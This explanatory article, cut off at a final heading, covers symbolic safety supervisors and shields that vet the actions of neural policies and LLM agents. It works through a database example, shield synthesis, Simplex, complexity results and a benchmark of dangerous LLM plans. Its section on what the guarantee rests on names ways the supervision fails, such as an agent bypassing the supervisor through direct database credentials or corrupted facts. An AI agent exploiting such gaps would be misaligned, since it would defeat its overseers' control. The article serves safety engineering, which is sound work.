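# Symbolic planners as auditable safety supervisors over neural policies

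## What is a symbolic safety supervisor?

A symbolic safety supervisor is a program that checks each action a neural policy proposes before the action takes effect. A neural policy is a trained network that chooses the next action from what it observes. It may be a robot controller or a language model that calls software tools, such as a database or an airline's booking system. The supervisor holds an explicit description of what every action requires and changes, and explicit rules about what must not happen. It uses these to allow the proposed action, block it or replace it with another.

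The idea predates the neural networks it is now applied to. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software robot that was told to bring disc use below 90% and did so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They wanted an agent to refuse such an order if it could find no harmless way to carry it out, and they wrote the prohibition in the kind of logical notation that planning programs already used for actions. The same problem now arises with language models that have access to tools. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring, in which a program checks actions while the agent works, is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on such agents.

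A supervisor can be very small. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon et al., 2026) puts one between a language model and a simulated household robot. The model writes a plan, and about 250 lines of hand-written Python check it step by step against a record with five entries: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. The robot must have found an object and have an empty hand before picking it up, and must open a container before putting anything in it. If the plan takes a potato out of a closed fridge, the check stops at that step and returns a typed reason, and the language model rewrites only the part of the plan that failed. The check uses no neural network and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

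### States, actions and plans

A state describes the facts that hold at one moment, such as that the table exists and the disc has 4 GB free. An action is something the agent can do, such as copying the table. The preconditions of an action are the facts that must hold for the action to be possible, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. For copying a table, the precondition is enough free space on the disc, and the effects are that a copy exists and the disc has less free space. The preconditions and effects of all the available actions together form the action model.

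A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It is executable if every action's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier actions produce. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write a single step as *s*ₜ₊₁ = γ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where the action model γ maps a state and an action possible in that state to exactly one next state.

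Most researchers write action models in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, designed it for a planning competition and meant it to express only the "physics" of a domain, with no advice about which actions to choose. A supervisor can therefore use the same notation, since a description of what deletion does is as useful to a program that stops deletions as to one that plans them. To keep the files short, any fact left out of the starting description counts as false, and any fact left out of an action's effects stays as it was. Every omission is therefore a claim about the domain, so an author who forgets an effect has stated that the action doesn't change that fact.

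*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) settled the notation for comparing numbers in preconditions and increasing or decreasing them in effects. It also kept the original division into two files. The domain file describes the actions, and the problem file lists the objects, starting facts and goal, so one domain can serve many problems. A supervisor can use a domain file unchanged, but it also needs the current facts at every step, which nobody can write down in advance. Turning observations, text or tool outputs into the model's symbols is a separate task called grounding.

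### A database agent with little room

Take an agent that looks after a database on a 10 GB disc. An old table occupies 3 GB and other data another 3 GB, which leaves 4 GB free. The agent can back up the old table, import new data, write to the old table, or wait. Somebody has also set up a scheduled job that deletes the old table after the agent's first two actions. The safety rule is that the table may disappear only if a fresh backup exists, and any write to the table makes an existing backup stale. In PDDL style the action model looks like this:

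```
(:action backup
  :precondition (and (table-exists) (>= (free-gb) 3))
  :effect (and (backup-fresh) (decrease (free-gb) 3)
               (increase (actions-done) 1)))

(:action import
  :precondition (>= (free-gb) 2)
  :effect (and (decrease (free-gb) 2)
               (increase (actions-done) 1)))

(:action write-to-table
  :precondition (table-exists)
  :effect (and (not (backup-fresh))
               (increase (actions-done) 1)))

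(:action wait
  :effect (increase (actions-done) 1))

(:action delete-table    ; the scheduled job, not the agent
  :precondition (and (table-exists) (= (actions-done) 2))
  :effect (and (not (table-exists)) (increase (free-gb) 3)))
```

The starting facts are `(table-exists)`, `(= (free-gb) 4)` and `(= (actions-done) 0)`. They do not include `(backup-fresh)`, so there is no fresh backup yet. If the agent backs up, free space falls from 4 GB to 1 GB. If it then waits, the job removes the table and free space returns to 4 GB, with the fresh backup still on the disc.

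The last entry uses PDDL notation loosely. An ordinary PDDL action is optional, but the scheduled job will run regardless, so the supervisor must treat the deletion as compulsory once the agent has acted twice. Classical planning does not allow for such events because it usually assumes, as Weld and Etzioni state explicitly, that the agent is the sole cause of change. The supervisor cannot block the job because it can intervene only between the agent and the database, so it can offer protection only by controlling the two actions before the deletion.

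### Safety specifications

The action model records which actions are possible, and deleting the table without a backup is possible. The rule against it belongs in a safety specification, the formal statement of what must never happen or must always happen first. *SLoSa* (2026), a project that trains small language models to plan for robots, separates these two kinds of fault when it checks a plan. An action whose preconditions fail is a precondition violation, and only a plan that could run from start to finish goes on to the safety check. Starting a backup with 2 GB free is a precondition violation. Backing up the table, writing to it, and then letting the job delete it is a safety violation, because every step can run but the data written after the backup are lost. By that standard, the household gate that Bui and colleagues call a safety monitor mostly catches impossible actions. It would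 block a possible but dangerous action only if someone had written the danger in as a precondition.

Specifications usually concern sequences of states, so people write them in temporal logic, which has operators for time. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added a small set of these operators to PDDL. "Always" (`always`) means that a condition holds in every state, and *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses it for the rule that no block may ever sit on top of a fragile one. "Eventually" (`sometime`) means that a condition holds in at least one state, such as all the blocks being on the table. "Before" (`sometime-before`) means that one condition must hold before another can, such as a user logging in before reading any data. PDDL3 does not allow temporal operators in preconditions, so a precondition concerns only the current state, while the specification covers the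 whole run.

For the database, the rule becomes

```
(always (or (table-exists) (backup-fresh)))
```

In every state, either the table or a fresh backup of it must exist. This one-line constraint is enough because nobody can write to a deleted table, so a backup that is fresh when the table is deleted stays fresh. Weld and Etzioni gave their software robot a constraint of the same form, requiring each file to either still exist or be on tape.

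It would be natural to reach for "before" instead and require a fresh backup at some point before the table disappears:

```
(sometime-before (not (table-exists)) (backup-fresh))
```

This formula is weaker than the `always` version, though both look like fair translations of "back up before deleting". If the agent backs up the table and then writes to it, a fresh backup existed in an earlier state, so this formula holds even though the job now destroys data that no backup contains. The `always` version fails on the same run.

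The PDDL manual by Ghallab and colleagues included safety constraints, illustrated with files that had no copy on tape. But a plan violated a constraint only if the constraint was false at the end, so an agent could delete the only copy of a file as long as it recreated the file before finishing. According to *PDDL papers*, a page from ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, the organisers of the 2000 competition left safety constraints out of their subset of the language, along with other features that had gone unused.

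A requirement that something "eventually" happen poses a different difficulty, because no single action violates it. An agent that has not yet imported the new data may still do so later. *MENTOR* (2026), a supervisor for language-model agents, handles this by blocking the call that ends the session until the task is complete.

Some specifications don't use temporal operators. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), for example, uses a danger score. Certain actions have a danger condition, and performing one while its condition holds raises the score. The plan fails if the final score exceeds a threshold, which the accompanying benchmark sets at zero. A higher threshold would tolerate minor dangers, and an action such as cleaning up a spill could lower the score again.

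For software, the action model is often a set of tool contracts, which specify what each tool's inputs must satisfy and what its outputs guarantee. *Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan against these contracts and the policy, and also checks that the plan cannot get stuck halfway. Other supervisors check one action at a time. A monitor considers only the history so far and the next proposed action. In *Sapien* (2026), for example, a tool call passes if adding it to the calls already made gives a valid beginning of some permitted sequence. Engineers compute a shield in advance from the action model and the specification so that a safe action always remains available.

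A run that breaks none of the written rules has conformance, which is a weaker property than safety. The rule may be the wrong one, as with the `sometime-before` formula, or the supervisor may believe that a backup is fresh when it is not. When a supervisor allows an action that is unsafe in reality, that is a false permission, and when it blocks one that is safe in reality, a false refusal. A supervisor that blocked everything would never commit a false permission and would be useless, so Dantas and colleagues treat the safe success rate as the main measure of enforcement:

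safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no violation of the specification) ÷ (all tasks)

### Planners, judges and interpretability

Planners read the same action models as supervisors, so the two are easy to confuse. A classical planner takes a starting state and a goal and searches for the entire sequence of actions. In the system of Jiang and colleagues, a language model only translates the task into PDDL, and the planner Fast Downward finds the plan. This combination succeeded on 78.0% of logistics problems, against 56.8% for the best of six language models that planned unaided. The software robot of Weld and Etzioni was also a planner. If a deletion would break a constraint, it could add a step to archive the file first, and it gave up on the deletion only if no repair worked. A supervisor in the strict sense can only allow or reject the next action that the neural policy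 proposes.

Why not let the planner do everything, then? Where the goal and the action model share a vocabulary, that may well be the better choice. *EvoPlan* (2026), which combines neural plan generation with symbolic checks, concedes that a classical planner matches or beats it on such tasks. Supervision makes sense when the neural policy contributes something the planner lacks, such as an understanding of a loosely worded request or the motor skill to carry out a step. The boundary does blur. *MENTOR* sends the agent advice about which call should come first, and when *EvoPlan* guards an existing policy it replaces a vetoed action with the candidate that satisfies the rule by the widest margin. <br>

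A second language model acting as judge also sits between proposal and execution, but it reaches its verdict differently from a symbolic supervisor. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) define the gates for an airline booking agent as fixed functions of the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, with "allow" and "reject" as the only outputs. They point out that a judge is another stochastic model call. A system that checks preconditions can still be using a judge. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) checks the precondition of every action that changes something, but its checker is a vision-language model that answers yes or no. The system blocks the action when the probability of "no" reaches a calibrated threshold, and raising that threshold means fewer wrong blocks and more wrong passes.

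Many supervisors rely on a language model for some judgments. *MENTOR* evaluates tool calls with a logic solver, but a language model labels the natural-language inputs that the solver needs. *Sapien* lets a policy use a language-model classifier to check individual conditions. In both, the symbolic part is only as reliable as the language model's labels.

Interpretability research examines a network's activations and weights to find out how the network arrived at an action or what it represents. A symbolic safety supervisor doesn't need this information. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the foundation model that plans for its lunar rover as an untrusted black box, and defines a planner as any mapping from the available information to a sequence of actions. The supervisor's record therefore doesn't show why the network proposed a forbidden action,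 or whether it will try again by another route.

### What its advocates claim

The appeal of supervisors rests on three claims, all of which need testing. One is that people can read the rules. In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) promise "auditable, machine-checkable compliance" for robots. In their worked example, a robot that fastens screws, an inspector can look up the torque limit of 0.6 newton metres in a table. But the system identifies the screw's thread size with a vision-language model, at a confidence of 0.70, and the inspector can't tell from the table whether that identification is right. Wickramarachchi et al. limit their promise to the abstract model and the stated assumptions, and they offer a design without experiments.

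Advocates also claim that verdicts are repeatable, meaning that the same proposal in the same state always gets the same answer. This is true almost by definition for a fixed function, and it helps when somebody has to reconstruct an incident. But repeatability is little evidence that the answer is correct. When Reddy and colleagues audited their airline gates one by one, the best had a precision of 100% over 161 interventions, while another, equally deterministic, had a precision of 5%, so nearly all of its interventions were wrong.

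The boldest claim is that the guarantees hold whatever the network does. Huang and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a rover that may try reversible actions when the planner proposes them, but must verify every precondition before an irreversible one. If the measurements are sound, the rover never executes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever planner it uses and even if the inventory records are entirely wrong. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound measurements, the rover executed no hazardous action, whereas a rule that acted on unverified assumptions executed a hazardous action in 7% of them. This independence from the network extends only to safety. To show that a run ends with either the goal achieved or a certified hold, Huang and colleagues have to assume a complete planner, so completing the task still depends on the network's quality.

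## How does the supervisor decide whether an action is safe?

The simplest supervisor tests only an action's preconditions, which determine whether the action is possible now. A monitor also checks what has happened so far, lookahead examines what could happen afterwards, and plan verification checks a complete sequence of actions before the first one runs. These checks can give different results. If the database agent first proposes to import the new data, a precondition test and a monitor both allow it, and the contents of the old table are then lost whatever the agent does next. Lookahead blocks the import but requires much more computation.

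### Testing the preconditions

To test preconditions, the supervisor looks up the proposed action in the action model and checks each precondition against the current facts. For example, importing requires 2 GB of disc space and 4 GB is free, so the action passes. The test takes one comparison per precondition.

Robots have run tests of this kind since about 1970. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described PLANEX1, a program that carried out plans for a wheeled robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. The planner, STRIPS, described each action by its preconditions and by the facts it deletes and adds, much as PDDL does now. PLANEX1 retested the relevant facts before every step, because sensors can be wrong and movements can fail. It was designed to finish the task rather than to prevent harm, so after a failed test the robot repeated an earlier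 step or made a new plan.

The test's weakness is that it covers only a single moment. An author can add a precondition to guard against a danger, for example by requiring a fresh backup before any import. That would stop the harmful import, but the agent could still lose the table by waiting twice, because no precondition can stop time from passing. The author must also work out the consequences by hand for every new hazard.

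### Watching the history

Some rules concern the order or timing of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank whose inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Whether the valve may close depends on when it opened, which can't be determined from the water level. To track this, a monitor runs a small automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them as events occur. The valve's automaton records how long ago the setting last changed. Before each action, the monitor works out which state the automaton would enter and blocks the action if that state counts as a violation.

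This works for rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2021) defines a bad prefix as a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Closing the valve after one second completes a bad prefix, while the requirement to import the data eventually has none. When every violation of a rule has a bad prefix, each check takes one table lookup however long the run has lasted, because the automaton's state summarises everything in the past that matters to the rule.

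The idea of watching a sequence and forbidding certain next steps comes from the supervisory control of discrete-event systems, a branch of control theory that deals with systems such as factory lines and communication protocols. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, surveyed the theory they had begun earlier in the decade. It treats the system under control as a generator of events, some of which a supervisor can disable (controllable events) and some of which it can't (uncontrollable events). Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the word "supervisor" was meant to contrast with "controller", which conventionally means something that forces things to happen.

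A monitor fails to protect the database because the event that breaks the rule, the scheduled deletion, is uncontrollable. The table still exists after the import and after whatever the agent does second, so the rule holds and the monitor allows both actions. By the time the monitor detects the violation, it is too late to block anything. A monitor is enough when the agent's own next action would break the rule. The supervisor has to look further ahead if the environment can break the rule, or if the agent can reach a position where every available action breaks it.

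### Shield synthesis as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the need to plan ahead with a car driving towards a cliff. The car must brake long before the edge, at a point where nothing abnormal has happened yet. To find such points automatically, engineers treat supervision as a game between the system and its environment. The system chooses an action, and the environment chooses one of the outcomes that the action model permits. The system wins if the run never violates the rule, however long it lasts. Treating the environment as an opponent, even if it isn't hostile, ensures that the solution covers every outcome in the model, including the unlikely ones.

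Write *f*(*s*, *a*) for the set of states that could follow if the agent performs action *a* in state *s*. The standard procedure, which Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, write out in full, starts from all the states that do not violate the rule and repeatedly discards the ones that offer no safe move:

```
W₀   = all states that do not violate the rule
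Wᵢ₊₁ = the states s in Wᵢ with a possible action a such that f(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ
```

The condition *f*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*ᵢ means that every outcome of the action stays inside the current set. Each round removes the states where no action meets this condition. Removing a state may disqualify actions that lead to it, so the procedure repeats until a round removes nothing, which must happen eventually if the number of states is finite. The remaining states form the winning region, *W*. The shield allows an action *a* in state *s* exactly when *f*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*.

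The supervisor has to discard these states because the environment can force a violation from any of them. From a state discarded in the first round, every action has an outcome that violates the rule. From a state discarded in a later round, every action has an outcome that either violates the rule or leads to a state discarded earlier. Conversely, if the system can remain for ever within a set of acceptable states, none of them is discarded, because each always keeps a qualifying action. *W* is therefore the largest set within which any supervisor could guarantee to keep the system, and, judged by the model, the shield interferes no more than it must. Wonham and colleagues trace this aim back to supervisory control, where disabling every controllable event was often a formally correct but trivial solution, so they required the supervisor to allow as much behaviour as possible.

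To enforce rules about history, Alshiekh and colleagues pair each state of the environment model with a state of the rule's automaton and play the game on the pairs. For the water tank, this gives 602 states. The tank must stay below 100 litres, water may enter at up to 2 litres per second, and there may be no outflow. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The algorithm derived this threshold, which is not in the specification, from the limits and the flow rates.

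### The database example, worked through

The database needs two adjustments before the algorithm can run. First, the counter `actions-done` would grow forever and make the number of states infinite, so the model stops counting at two, because higher values make no difference. Second, a turn in which the agent does nothing counts as `wait`, because the schedule keeps running. Once two actions are done, only the environment can move, and it can only carry out the deletion. A state in which the deletion is due therefore survives only if the deletion leads to a surviving state.

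Twelve states are reachable without breaking the rule:

| Situation | Fresh backup | Free space | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no | 4 GB | keeps it; allows back up, write, wait |
| After backing up | yes | 1 GB | keeps it; allows wait |
| After importing | no | 2 GB | removes it in round 2 |
| After writing or waiting | no | 4 GB | keeps it; allows back up |
| Deletion due, with backup | yes | 1 GB | keeps it |
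| Deletion due, no fresh backup (four states) | no | 0, 1, 2 or 4 GB | removes all four in round 1 |
| Table deleted, backup remains (three states) | yes | 4, 2 or 0 GB | keeps them; allows wait, and import if there is room |

In the first round, the algorithm removes the four states in which the deletion is due and no fresh backup exists. In the second, it removes the state after importing. A backup needs 3 GB and only 2 GB are free there, so the agent can only import again, write or wait, and each of these leads to a state removed in the first round. The third round removes nothing, which leaves seven states in *W*.

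The shield therefore refuses `import` at the start, even though its precondition holds and importing would not immediately break the rule. The agent can instead back up the table, wait for the job to delete it, and then import the new data, which now fits. The agent gets the same new data as if it had imported first, and the old data survive in the backup.

The shield also allows some actions that a cautious human author might have forbidden. The agent may write to the table before backing up, since there is still time for a backup on the next turn, but after that write the shield allows only a backup. If the agent backs up first, the shield blocks any further write, because that would make the backup stale with no turn left for another.

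Separate shields for separate rules can conflict when combined. Suppose we add a rule that at least 2 GB must always stay free. A shield for this rule alone would never run out of safe actions, since waiting uses no space. If a supervisor allows whatever both shields allow, the agent may wait on its first turn. On its second turn, the backup rule permits only a backup, which the space rule forbids, so no action is left. Corsi and colleagues handle such conflicts by intersecting the permitted actions and then running the removal procedure again on the result. Here the second run would discard the start state, which means that no supervisor can enforce both rules on this disc. The engineer learns this before the agent acts.

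### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A finished shield can act before or after the neural policy, and Alshiekh and colleagues give a construction for both. A *preemptive* shield acts before the policy. At each step, it computes the actions that keep the run inside *W* and gives the policy that list. The database agent's first list would contain backing up, writing and waiting, but not `import`. The policy can choose any action on the list, but it has to be able to accept a list that changes between steps.

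In *post-posed* shielding, the policy proposes an action, and the shield passes it on if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. This suits a policy that someone else has already trained, because the policy needs no information about the shield. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) uses this arrangement for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates spoken-style commands into numerical settings such as gait and speed, and the shield corrects the settings before the robot moves.

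Correcting an unsafe action is difficult because the supervisor has to choose a substitute. The basic construction uses an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance. In the database example, it could replace a request to import with a write to the old table, which would be safe at that point but isn't what anybody asked for. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the policy should submit a ranking of actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one and choose for itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues choose the safe command numerically closest to the proposed one, and call the best choice of intervention an open problem. Numerical distance is meaningful for steering angles and speeds, but it is much less clear what the nearest safe alternative to a database command would be.

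### Searching for a way out at run time

Engineers can't always compute *W* in advance, because the model may be too large or may change while the agent works. A supervisor can instead search forward from the current state, for example by applying the proposed action in the model and then asking a planner for a continuation that obeys the rule and ends in a state known to be permanently safe. After `backup`, the planner would immediately find one, which is to wait and let the job delete the table. After `import`, it would find none. One such plan is enough to justify the action if effects are certain, but if they are uncertain, the planner needs a response to each possible outcome. If the search runs out of time, the supervisor has to refuse the action, since it has no evidence that a safe continuation exists.

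Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead takes less computation. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses the time before the agent's next decision to compute, for each available action, the probability of a violation within the next *k* steps. It blocks an action if its risk is too high relative to the safest alternative. This avoids a large precomputed table but gives up the guarantee about runs of any length. In the database example, the loss comes on the third move, after the import and one more action, so a two-move search would allow the import. The relative threshold is another weakness because it always allows at least one action. After an import, when every action leads to the loss, it would allow them all.

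Könighofer and colleagues also give no upper limit on how long the computation takes, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for an answer. That condition is reasonable for a service robot in a corridor but would be a poor fit for the database agent, because the deletion gets closer while the agent waits.

The Simplex architecture avoids open-ended search by choosing its fallback controller in advance. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, running alongside a simple one that engineers have verified. The system accepts a command from the complex controller if the simple controller could still keep the system stable in the resulting state, and rejects it otherwise. Nobody has to be able to tell whether the command is correct. The Boeing 777 followed the same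 principle, and its sophisticated new flight software was supposed to stay within the limits that older control laws, developed for the 747, could handle. The unverified part can also be a person, such as a patient who presses a button to get more morphine from a pump.

Simplex requires only the set of states from which the chosen fallback works, so there is no game to solve. That set lies inside *W* but may be much smaller, depending on how good the fallback is. For the database, the fallback "back up if there is no fresh backup and enough room, otherwise wait" works from all seven states in *W*, so a Simplex supervisor would make the same decisions as the shield. If the fallback were "always wait", the set would exclude even the start state. The fallback must also be trustworthy, although *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) proposes a variant that uses runtime checks instead of verifying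 the fallback in advance.

### Verifying a whole plan

If the neural policy commits to a sequence of actions, a supervisor can check the whole sequence before any action runs. It starts from the current facts, tests the first step's preconditions, applies its effects, checks the rule, and then does the same for the next step. For the sequence of backup, wait, deletion and import, free space goes from 4 GB to 1, 1, 4 and 2 GB, and the rule holds throughout. A plan to import and then back up fails at the second step because there is too little free space. A plan to import and then wait can run, but the deletion that follows breaks the rule.

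STRIPS already did most of this checking for a robot in 1971. Fikes reports that before it released a plan, it proved that each action's preconditions would hold when the action was executed and that the goal would hold at the end. It had no separate safety rule, but its proof about the goal goes beyond what any of the weaker checks provide. A shield, for example, can keep an agent safe forever without helping it achieve anything. Verifying a plan takes modest computation when effects are certain, since each step needs one precondition test and one check of the safety rule, but the verifier must follow every branch when effects are uncertain.

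Plan verification can miss a violation that happens after the plan ends. A plan that consists only of `import` passes, because after one action the table still exists and the deletion is not yet due. The next plan then starts from a state with no safe continuation. The verifier must therefore also require the plan to end in *W* or in another state with a known safe continuation.

The larger weakness is that events may not go as planned. Fikes works through a task in which the robot must push three boxes together while its records contain three mistakes. One box is not where the records place it, another is missing from the records, and a door recorded as open is closed. STRIPS finds a plan that would work if the records were correct. The robot then bumps into the unrecorded box, takes a picture and corrects its records. Later it finds the door closed and plans a new route through other rooms.

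PLANEX1 coped with this by working out which facts the remaining steps depended on at each point in the plan. It calculated these sets backwards from the goal, adding each action's preconditions and leaving out whatever that action would bring about. Before every step, it looked for the latest point in the plan whose facts all held, so it could skip a push when two boxes were already together, or repeat a step that had failed. Testing during execution complements verification in advance, and PLANEX1 depended on both. Discovering a problem during execution only delays a robot that bumps into a box, but it may be too late for a safety supervisor, because an unexpected deletion can't be undone.

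### What the guarantee rests on

The shield's guarantee is a theorem with a short proof, and the proof shows exactly what people must get right. It needs four conditions:

1. **A safe start.** The run begins in a state that belongs to *W*.
2. **A complete model.** Every transition that can really happen appears in the action model. If the world can go from *s* to *s*′ when the agent does *a*, then *s*′ is in *f*(*s*, *a*), even if something other than the agent caused the change.
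3. **Correct symbols.** At every step, the facts in the supervisor's record match reality.
4. **No way round.** Every action passes through the supervisor before it takes effect.

Under these conditions the real run never leaves *W*, and so never breaks the rule.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The run starts in *W* by condition 1. Suppose it is in a state *s* in *W* after *t* steps. Condition 3 ensures that the supervisor's decision concerns *s* itself. Condition 4 ensures that the agent can only perform an action *a* that the supervisor has allowed, which means that *f*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*. The actual next state is in *f*(*s*, *a*) by condition 2, so the run is still in *W* after *t* + 1 steps and, by induction, after any number of steps. The same reasoning applies when only the environment can move, such as when the deletion is due, because the algorithm kept only states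 from which every such move stays in *W*. The supervisor can't get stuck, because the algorithm discarded any state without a permitted move.

The neural policy plays no part in this argument, so all the risk moves into the four conditions.

Each of these requirements can fail. The start is unsafe if somebody installs the supervisor after the agent has imported the data, because by then no choice of actions can save the table. The model is incomplete if, for example, it omits another program that fills the disc. The symbols are wrong if a backup job reports success without writing a usable copy. The agent can bypass the supervisor if it holds a password that gives it direct access to the database. Sha also requires that faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the protective software, and that the protective software responds in time.

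The proof holds only if the model includes every outcome that can occur. Including outcomes that never occur doesn't invalidate the proof, but it may shrink *W* and make the shield refuse safe actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore build their models to overestimate what can happen. They divide a robot's continuous surroundings into a grid and include every cell that a movement might reach. They acknowledge that the resulting shield may find no safe action where one exists.

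In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to construct a shield, the shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game enters a "paradise state" from which the system always wins. Taken literally, this means that the shield permits every action from then on. That makes sense within the game, because the guarantee no longer applies, but it would be worrying in a deployed system. A supervisor built this way should raise an alarm or fall back to a restricted set of actions at that point.

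Even if all four conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the written rule, which may be as faulty as the `sometime-before` formula.

### How much computation it takes

It is easy to check a given plan but hard to decide whether any plan exists. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that this decision is PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. As Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recall in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1*, the result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The proof describes a computer with limited memory as a planning problem. Facts record the contents of the memory, each action carries out one instruction, and a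 plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. Helmert and Röger (2025) present the proof step by step in *Computational Complexity of Planning*.

Uncertainty makes planning harder still, as does hiding some of the facts:

| Question | Worst-case complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Does a plan exist if effects are certain? | PSPACE-complete | Bylander |
| Does one exist if effects are uncertain but all facts are visible? | EXP-complete (exponential time) | Helmert and Röger |
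| Does one exist if effects are uncertain and some facts are hidden? | 2-EXP-complete (doubly exponential time) | Helmert and Röger |
| Can any system satisfy a given temporal-logic formula, whatever the environment does? | 2-EXP-complete | Arteche and Hermo |

These results assume a planning problem that lists every concrete action separately. According to Helmert and Röger, writing general actions with parameters, as PDDL does, usually increases the complexity by another exponential. If numbers can grow without limit, most versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The database stays manageable because its disc has a fixed size and its counter stops at two.

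By comparison, solving a safety game takes little computation per state. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives the time as proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions. An efficient program keeps a count of the actions still open in each state and works backwards from the violations, so it handles each transition only once instead of sweeping through all the states in every round. But it needs a complete list of the states as input, and the length of that list is usually the problem. Thirty yes-or-no facts already give about a billion combinations. Wonham and colleagues mention a factory cell of ten machines with five states each, which has about ten million states in total, and they describe how the first attempts to apply supervisory control in industry ran into this state explosion.

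Temporal logic makes the problem harder, because a short formula can stand for a very large game. The time needed to solve it can grow doubly exponentially, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For an input of size 10, 2^(2^*n*) already has more than 300 digits. No algorithm can avoid this worst case, because the lower bound has been proved without relying on any conjecture. Engineers get round it by restricting the formulas they use. Arteche and Hermo survey several of these restricted fragments, including GR(1), for which the time is only singly exponential.

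With a shield, most of this work happens before the agent starts. In Rodríguez and Sánchez's experiments, the finished shield needed about 0.1 milliseconds per step because it only had to look up a transition and sometimes calculate a correction. A planner that searches for a continuation at run time must repeat the search at every decision, and a plan verifier must run its check whenever the policy submits a new plan.

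Designers usually keep synthesis tractable by leaving details out of the model. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the computation their shield requires depends on the rule and on a coarse description of the environment, not on everything the policy observes. The water-tank shield needs the water level and the valve setting, but not the heater's energy consumption, which the policy is trained to reduce. But every omission must satisfy condition 2. If a missing fact can affect what happens next, the model must allow for all the outcomes it could produce. A small model therefore makes the shield more restrictive than a detailed one would, or makes it unsafe if the model's author has overlooked something.

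## How well does supervision work for trained policies and robots?

A shield's guarantee holds whatever the neural policy does, so it doesn't show how often the policy would cause harm without a shield. Only experiments can measure that, and the largest experiment to date tested language models without any supervisor.

### How often language models plan something dangerous

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (April 2026) presents DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks for robots. Its scenarios come from collections of household tasks, a database of social norms and injury records from US emergency departments. The language model receives the goal, the starting facts and the action model in PDDL. Those facts may include a child standing near the table, but the input doesn't identify which actions are dangerous. If the task is to put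 down a knife, either leaving it on the table or shutting it in a drawer achieves the goal, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach. A fixed program then runs the plan and checks whether any action met its danger condition.

The researchers ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of them, but 28.3% of its plans were dangerous. So were 48.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans and 18.5% of those from GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, the safest of the 23. These rates don't estimate how often a household robot would do harm, because the researchers chose tasks that a panel of seven models had struggled with, and newer models have replaced all the commercial ones tested.

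The more durable finding concerns what improves as models grow. The researchers wanted to score danger avoidance separately from planning skill, so they also ran the plans that didn't work, patching the state whenever a precondition failed, and recorded whether any danger occurred. Across the 23 models, the two abilities combined almost by multiplication:

share of tasks done safely ≈ share of tasks with a working plan × share of plans that avoid danger

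Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of plans that worked by 26.8 percentage points but the share that avoided danger by only 4.5. Once nearly every plan works, a model can become much safer only by getting better at avoiding danger. Training can improve this somewhat, since three commercial reasoning models avoided danger in 71–81% of their plans, while no open model exceeded 57%.

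A supervisor that held the benchmark's own danger conditions would catch every dangerous plan, but only because those conditions define what counts as dangerous. In practice, somebody has to think of the conditions first. This is harder for social dangers, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service, than for physical ones, because a sensor can detect a spill but not whether an interruption is unwelcome. GPT-5 also needs more help with social dangers, since it planned safely in only 63.5% of those tasks, compared with 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers.

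A symbolic check has a clear advantage when the model has many irrelevant options. When the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the share of safe plans fell by 18.6 points on average. GPT-5-mini still reached nearly every goal, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points. A supervisor tests the same conditions on a proposed action no matter how many other actions are available.

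### Four systems that add a check

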